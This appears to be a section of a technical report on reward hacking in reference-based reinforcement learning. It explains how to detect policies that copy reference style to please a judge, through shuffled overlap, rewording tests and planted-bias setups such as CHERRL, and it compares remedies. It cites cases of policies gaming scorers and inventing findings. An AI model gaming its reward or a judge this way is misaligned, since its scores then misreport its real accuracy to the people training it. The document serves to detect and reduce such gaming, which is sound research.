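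In the invented run, overlap with the right reference rises by 0.12, from 0.18 to 0.30. Overlap with shuffled references rises by 0.11, from 0.08 to 0.19. So 0.11 of the 0.12 could be style that the references share, which leaves 0.01 specific to the right reference. If the change in the gap between the two overlaps has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that 0.01 runs from about −0.003 to 0.023, so it could be due to chance.

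The 0.11 rise in shuffled overlap might not all be due to style, because F1 also rises when an answer gets shorter without losing any shared words. The answers shrink from 1.7 to 1.1 times the length of their references, which could by itself raise the shuffled overlap from 0.08 to about 0.10. The change in length doesn't explain the rest of the rise to 0.19.

References should be shuffled only within one type of task. If exam solutions were shuffled with friendly chat replies, much of the style that the policy has learned for each type would look specific to individual prompts.

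Suppose instead that the shuffled overlap had risen only from 0.08 to 0.09. Most of the gain would then be specific to each prompt's own reference, and on held-out prompts the most likely reason would be better content. The developer could test this by repeating the comparison on prompts that the policy answered correctly at both steps. If the gain nearly disappears, it probably came from the policy getting more answers right.

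Shuffled overlap can rise because the policy learned its style from these references or because it moved towards the way most capable models write. A second set of references to the same prompts, written by someone else, can help to distinguish the two. If the answers move equally towards both sets, the change is probably general, but if they move mainly towards the set used in training, the policy more likely learned its style from those references.

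Even then, the judge may not have caused the change. A control run like Zhou's would show how much overlap rises without a judge that can reward style. It would use the same prompts and starting model but reward only correct final answers. Where a program can't check the answers, the control could use the same judge without giving it the references.

### Rewording late answers

The overlap measures show whether the policy has moved towards its references, but not whether it earned reward by doing so. To find out, the developer can reword answers from late in training without changing their claims, then have the same judge score the reworded versions against the same references.

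In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used rewording to study process reward models, which score the steps of a solution without a reference answer. Rewording ordinary solutions changed most scores by less than 0.1. But when they trained a policy on competition maths problems with these scores as the reward, it reached scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the reward gain disappeared when the answers were reworded. Even if rewording barely changes a scorer's results before training, the scorer may therefore still reward a style that the policy develops during training, so the rewording test needs answers from late in the run.

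A language model can do the rewording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4.1 to keep a response's meaning while sharing as few words with the original as possible. They read 40 of the results and found 39 valid. The other failed because the question had a single correct answer, such as the name of a country. The instructions for this test should therefore tell the model to leave names, numbers, formulas and code unchanged.

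The model that rewords the answers shouldn't see the references, or it might correct mistakes and add missing points. It should keep each answer's length and layout so that only the wording changes, though a separate version can change the layout. The developer should then confirm that the new text shares fewer words with the reference, and rerun the correctness check to make sure the rewording hasn't changed which answers are right.

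Answers from an earlier step need the same treatment, because rewording can make any text a little worse. The invented run gives these scores:

| Answers | Step 200 | Step 600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Reworded | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Rewording lowers the reward for the earlier answers by 0.02 and for the later ones by 0.09. This reduces the gain since step 200 from 0.10 to 0.03, so about 70% of the original gain depends on wording. Overlap rose over those steps but accuracy didn't, so reference mimicry is a likely explanation.

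The judge might still have scored the later wording higher regardless of how the reference was worded. To check, the developer can reword the references instead, as in the test before training, and see whether scores fall much more for the late answers than for the early ones.

A small drop in reward after rewording doesn't rule out copying. The judge may be rewarding the references' length or layout, which this version of the test leaves unchanged. The policy may also have copied wording that earns no reward, perhaps because it learned that wording together with something that did. The reward that remains after rewording isn't necessarily for correctness either, since the judge may accept false claims however the policy words them.

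### Testing the procedure with a planted bias

Nobody knows how much copying these measurements would miss. One way to find out is to build a judge with a known preference for resemblance, train a policy on it, and see whether the procedure detects the copying. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that would need little change. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. Another looks only for a planted feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself, and adds a bonus:

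reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus, where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not

Because CHERRL records the two parts of the reward separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving. They trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO on two datasets, with four planted features on each. The policy exploited six of the eight, starting between steps 68 and 478. They counted exploitation as having started only when the full reward diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature also appeared in a sizeable share of the top-scoring answers. The same rule would suit copying, with overlap with the reference answer in place of the planted feature.

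To plant a bias towards resemblance, the developer could give the bonus to answers whose overlap with their own reference exceeds a threshold. An exact-match check could replace the rubric score, so that the rest of the reward doesn't depend on style. Some of the starting model's answers should already pass the threshold, since Wang and colleagues suspect that their policy missed two features that were too rare in its answers. The policy would probably find resemblance early, because in their runs it sooner exploited features that tended to occur in good answers, and correct answers often share words with the reference.

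The size of the bonus should vary too. Raising one feature's weight from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation only from step 133 to step 70. Wang and colleagues didn't try weights below 0.3, but a real judge's preference for resemblance may be much weaker. GRPO can magnify weak preferences, so runs at 0.1 and 0.01 would be especially informative. A run with no bonus would show how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

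The study of reasoning judges, which fine-tuned its training judges on scores from the gold-standard judge, suggests a more realistic but less precise way to plant a bias. A developer could slightly raise those scores for answers that resemble a reference, then fine-tune a judge on them. The bias would then be part of the judge's own behaviour, as it would be in practice, but the developer would have to measure its strength with the four-answer test before using the judge in training. The experiments by Zhou and by Mahmoud and colleagues relied on errors the judges already made, so they show how to measure a bias but not how to plant one.

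Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to compare automatic detectors that had access to the answers and rewards but not the planted feature. An agent that could compare answers from different steps and run calculations found the exploitation in all six runs. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed it in three. People reading answers for signs of copying should likewise compare early and late answers to the same prompts, count any pattern they notice across the saved versions of the model, and then read more closely around the steps where it becomes common.

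## Changing the reward to reduce copying

To reduce copying, a developer can change what the scorer compares. Coarser scores may mask a judge's slight preference for answers that resemble the reference, but the judge's prompt still contains the reference's wording. Other remedies hide that wording, vary it or replace the judge. Most of the evidence for these other remedies shows whether the trained models improved, not whether they copied less.

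### Turning the reference into a rubric

A rubric can convey a reference's content without its wording. A language model reads the reference and writes a list of criteria, and a judge scores each rollout against the list without seeing the reference. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

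One experiment used about 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, all from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. In the rubric runs below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the answer against the reference | 31.7% |
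| Rubrics that a model wrote without references | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from references | 35.9% |

Replacing the reference with a rubric written from it raised the score by 4.2 points. Rubrics written without references scored only 0.3 points higher than the direct comparison, although the paper reports even this as a significant improvement. A model that writes better rubrics may make up for some of the missing information. Gunjal and colleagues had several models write rubrics without references, and GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%.

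These scores measure quality, not copying. HealthBench, like the training reward, grades with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the rubric-trained policy scored only slightly higher than the policy trained with the reference in the judge's prompt.

Fine-tuning on expert answers gave the lowest HealthBench score, so sounding like an expert doesn't seem to raise the score much. Copied style is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 23.9% to 31.7%, but the policy may also have copied. Comparing these runs could test for copying directly, because they share a starting model and a judge. If answers from the policy whose judge was given the reference overlap more with shuffled references, then withholding the reference probably reduced copying.

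### How the reference's style gets into the criteria

One example in the paper is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount), but recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table lists shortened versions of the criteria that a model wrote from this reference, with the weights used in training.

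| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq before giving the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Includes the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
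| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Some of these criteria describe how the reference presents its answer. One requires the calculation and the dose to appear in a set order, and another requires the answer to repeat the patient's data. One version of the method computes the reward by adding up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and dividing by the total weight, 5.3. The answer "Give about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit at once is risky" meets criteria worth 2.6, so its reward is 0.49. An answer that follows all the reference's steps but recommends 300 mEq misses only one criterion, so its reward is 0.81.

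*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, in which meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one. It discusses scoring a group of criteria as one item, which earns credit only if the answer meets them all. A developer could go further and give no reward unless the dose is right. The wrong answer would then get nothing, but the short correct answer would still lose half its reward.

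Another option is to keep only the essential criteria. In a separate HealthBench experiment, this lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the other criteria helped somewhat. Removing only the criteria that a correct answer could fail might work better. To find them, someone can write correct answers that take a different approach from the reference and check which criteria they fail.

A short reference has less style to pass on. For one question, the reference was a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric had seven criteria, but most came from the question, which asked for explanations that the reference didn't give.

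Rubrics also have drawbacks unrelated to copying. Mahmoud and colleagues found that they can reward complete answers over accurate ones. Judges also make mistakes on individual criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that wrongly passed 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. Dropping the reference altogether, even as a source for the rubric, is risky too. In Zhou's experiment, the policy got a reference-free judge to accept its answers without becoming more accurate.

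### Keeping only the final answer or the facts

A scorer that checks only the final answer gives the policy no reward for imitating the reference's explanation. The policy can still learn to copy the format of the reference's answer, such as "$75" instead of "75 dollars", if the scorer rejects other formats.

Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct ones. On general science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58%. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these were usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. In one experiment with a checker that rejected answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

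A language model can recognise more forms of a correct answer than a rule can, but it may also accept more wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, a model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and a rule accepted none. A compromise is to use a small model to check only the answers that the rule rejects. This improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

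Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which might count as equal if the question asks for an approximate value but not if it asks for an exact one. Its method collects a checker's recurring mistakes and adds code or instructions to correct them, testing each change on earlier cases first.

For an explanation, the developer can reduce the reference to the facts that every correct answer must contain. In the coat problem, the only such fact is the final price. The reference also mentions $100, but a correct answer could skip that step by multiplying 1.25 by 0.75 and taking 93.75% of $80. Including $100 in the list would push the policy towards the reference's method. The scorer must also penalise false additions, or the policy may learn to list every fact that might match. Summaries are harder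 to reduce because two good ones can include different details.

Nobody appears to have compared a policy trained against full references with one trained against facts taken from them, so the benefit is an inference. The main drawback is that a clear explanation gets no more reward than a confusing one with the same facts.

### Using references in several styles

If the references differ in style, learning any one style raises the policy's reward by less. The size of this effect depends on how the scorer combines the references. With the three wordings of the coat answer from earlier, a word-counting scorer that picks one reference at random gives the highest average score to "The coat now costs $75". If the scorer instead uses the best match among all three, each wording scores 1.00, so the reward doesn't favour any of them.

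Scoring an answer by its best match among several references can still rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The wrong answer "The coat now costs $80" scores 0.80, while the correct answer "It is $75 now" scores 0.67. Extra references make an overlap metric more tolerant of different wording, but they don't help it detect a wrong number.

With a judge, the developer could write each reference in two contrasting styles and alternate between them, using the same version for every rollout in a group. In the invented test of prompt A, the original style lost its lead when the reference changed style, so alternating would cut that lead from 0.12 to an average of 0.035. In groups where every answer is correct, GRPO's division could shrink the average lead further, because it gives groups scored against either version similar weight, however large the gap between styles. The policy never sees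 which version is in use, so it can't adapt to it. But it would still gain from copying any feature that both versions share, such as length.

A language model can do most of the rewriting. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 reword a large set of reference answers. They checked 2,000 of the results by hand and found them all valid.

There is little evidence on the effect of training against several references. BLEUBERI's five-reference run was inconclusive. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on maths problems and got slightly better results after adding other correct forms of each answer. Neither experiment measured copying.

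### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Some methods replace the judge with the policy's own probabilities. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. A program then swaps that answer for the reference and calculates how probable the policy finds each of the reference's tokens, given the reasoning. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, two of the methods use these rewards:

VeriFree: reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

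RLPR: reward = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) and *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) both remove the judge, and with it any bias the judge has toward answers that resemble the reference. But their reward depends on the reference's exact words, so the wording may matter more than it did with a judge.

Copying matters least when the reference is very short. If only one string of text is correct, the VeriFree reward equals the policy's chance of producing it, so on average it gives the same reward as exact matching. Zhou and colleagues used only references with fewer than seven tokens. Their loss also directly raises the probability of the reference, and raises it more when the reasoning makes the reference likely. The policy therefore learns from the reference's text, as the summarization model did under the mixed loss that kept ROUGE-trained summaries readable.

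Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them because one unexpected word can dominate a product. The policy gives the reference's word a low probability if it would have used a synonym. With token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.006. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

Averaging also reduces the weight of a word that matters. Suppose one rollout's reasoning reaches the wrong price, $80, but the policy is about to phrase its answer like the reference. Another rollout's reasoning reaches the correct price, $75, but the policy is about to phrase its answer differently, as "It is $75 now".

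| Reasoning | "The" | "coat" | "now" | "costs" | "$75" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, reference's phrasing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Right price, other phrasing | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The wrong reasoning gets a higher reward, and it would also get a higher reward if the product were used (0.033 versus 0.018). A policy could raise its reward this way by drafting sentences in the references' usual style while it reasons.

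On real answers, the reward does much better than this example suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR's reward ranks a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based reward and 69% for a model trained to check answers. Training with RLPR's reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6. A rule-based reward gave 52.6 and VeriFree 49.4. The benchmark questions have known answers, so the higher average means the policy became more accurate, whatever else it learned.

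*NOVER* (2025) describes a related method that ranks rollouts by the reference's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are under the model. The method uses no judge, but in early versions the policy still hacked the reward, and its reasoning either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to little more than a keyword. For comparison, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. With a lenient prompt, the policy learned to give rough ideas instead of precise answers, and its accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. Accuracy was 21.6% with a strict prompt and 36.6% with NOVER.

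### Do probability rewards cause copying?

A correct paraphrase gets too little credit under these rewards, because they score the reference's words and not the policy's. Huang and colleagues argue that RLPR therefore overfits to the references. They add a small bonus for answers that differ:

reward = 0.99 × r(reference) + 0.01 × gap

Here r(reference) is RLPR's average probability, and the gap is r(reference) minus the same average for the policy's own answer. The bonus applies only if the gap is at most a tenth of r(reference). The rationale is that an answer with such a small gap is probably equivalent to the reference, but with wording to which the policy assigns a slightly lower probability.

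They also came closest to testing for copying. During training, they measured the probability that each policy gave to the original references and to reworded versions. The policy trained with the bonus gave both a higher probability than the RLPR policy did, so its preference for the original wording may not have weakened. A clearer test would compare the gap between the two probabilities with the same gap in the starting model.

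The policy with the bonus also averaged higher on seven general benchmarks, at 46.5 against RLPR's 37.0. The bonus probably explains only part of this gap. On three of those benchmarks, the RLPR policy averaged 52.8, Huang and colleagues' run without the bonus averaged 59.2, and their run with it averaged 62.6.

Long references cause a different problem for VeriFree's reward, because the product of their token probabilities is close to zero. Even if every token in a 200-token reference has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several probability rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On maths problems with short answers, all the rewards worked about as well as a right-or-wrong reward or slightly better. On long proofs and general instructions, the policy learned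 almost nothing from VeriFree's product.

Taking the logarithm avoids such tiny numbers by turning the product into a sum. Policies trained with this reward predicted long references only as well as fine-tuned ones did, and they almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. RLPR's average had nearly the same effect. Without the reasoning, the training amounts to fine-tuning on the references, which is direct imitation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning with a KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning, but both made the results worse. On these long tasks, they measured only how well the policies predicted the references, so the results don't show whether the answers were correct.

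### Training a judge to recognise references

Another approach is to keep training the judge, so that the policy can't exploit one set of preferences for long. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, call their version Reinforced Adversarial Learning. As in the experiment by Chi and colleagues described earlier, the judge trains alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's answers from the references. The policy's reward for an answer is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is a reference.

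This does make resemblance the goal. For any feature of an answer, an ideal judge that could see only that feature would give:

reward = share of references with it / (share of references with it + share of rollouts with it)

Suppose 90% of references and 50% of rollouts open with "The coat now costs". A rollout with that opening gets 0.9/1.4 = 0.64, and one without it gets 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. The policy learns to use the opening more often until 90% of its answers have it, and then both kinds of answer get 0.5. By the same logic, the policy gains nothing from being more accurate than the references, because the judge could use the difference to identify its answers.

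Bou and colleagues argue that such a judge would teach more than length, format and word choice, because once the policy has matched these, the judge must look for deeper differences such as correctness. They tested this on tasks where they could check the answers, but did not use those checks in the reward.

| Task | Right-or-wrong reward | Trained judge | Fine-tuning on references |
|---|---|---|---|
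| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

The judge clearly learned something about correctness from examples alone, though some of these runs were longer than those with the right-or-wrong reward. But the answers are numbers, expressions and formulas, which leave little room for style, so the results can't show that a policy writing long answers would learn the references' substance rather than just copy their style.

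In an open-ended test, the policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles. Biomedical researchers and doctoral students compared each abstract with the real one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Later in training, the policy's abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, as a real proposal might, but it must have invented these findings because it had only the title. This was acceptable because the task asked for plausible abstracts, but the same reward could encourage invention in answers that need to be true.

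The method's advantage is clearer in preventing the collapse seen with the hotel review. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues rewarded a policy for generating biomedical abstracts that a fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 judge classified as real. By the end of training, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical.

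The main drawback is the need for a large judge model. The grant experiment used a judge with 235 billion parameters to train a policy with 32 billion, and results still fluctuated during training. On the code puzzles, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 71.8%.

### Matching remedies to tasks

The table assumes someone has checked the references. "Tested against copying" means researchers measured whether the remedy made the policy's answers less like the references in style.

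| Remedy | Best suited to | What the policy can still copy | Tested against copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the reference | Open-ended answers with several requirements | Steps, order and coverage, if the criteria include them | No |
| Final answer only | Questions with one right answer | Notation and units | No, but the scorer ignores all other text |
| List of necessary facts | Explanations with agreed content | The reference's method, if the list includes its steps | No |
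| References in several styles | Answers that can take many forms | Whatever the references have in common | No |
| Probability of the reference | Answers of a few words | The exact wording | Partly: Huang and colleagues measured the probability of reworded answers |
| Judge trained to recognise references | Tasks with many good examples and no reliable scorer | Anything that sets the references apart | No, because resemblance is the goal |
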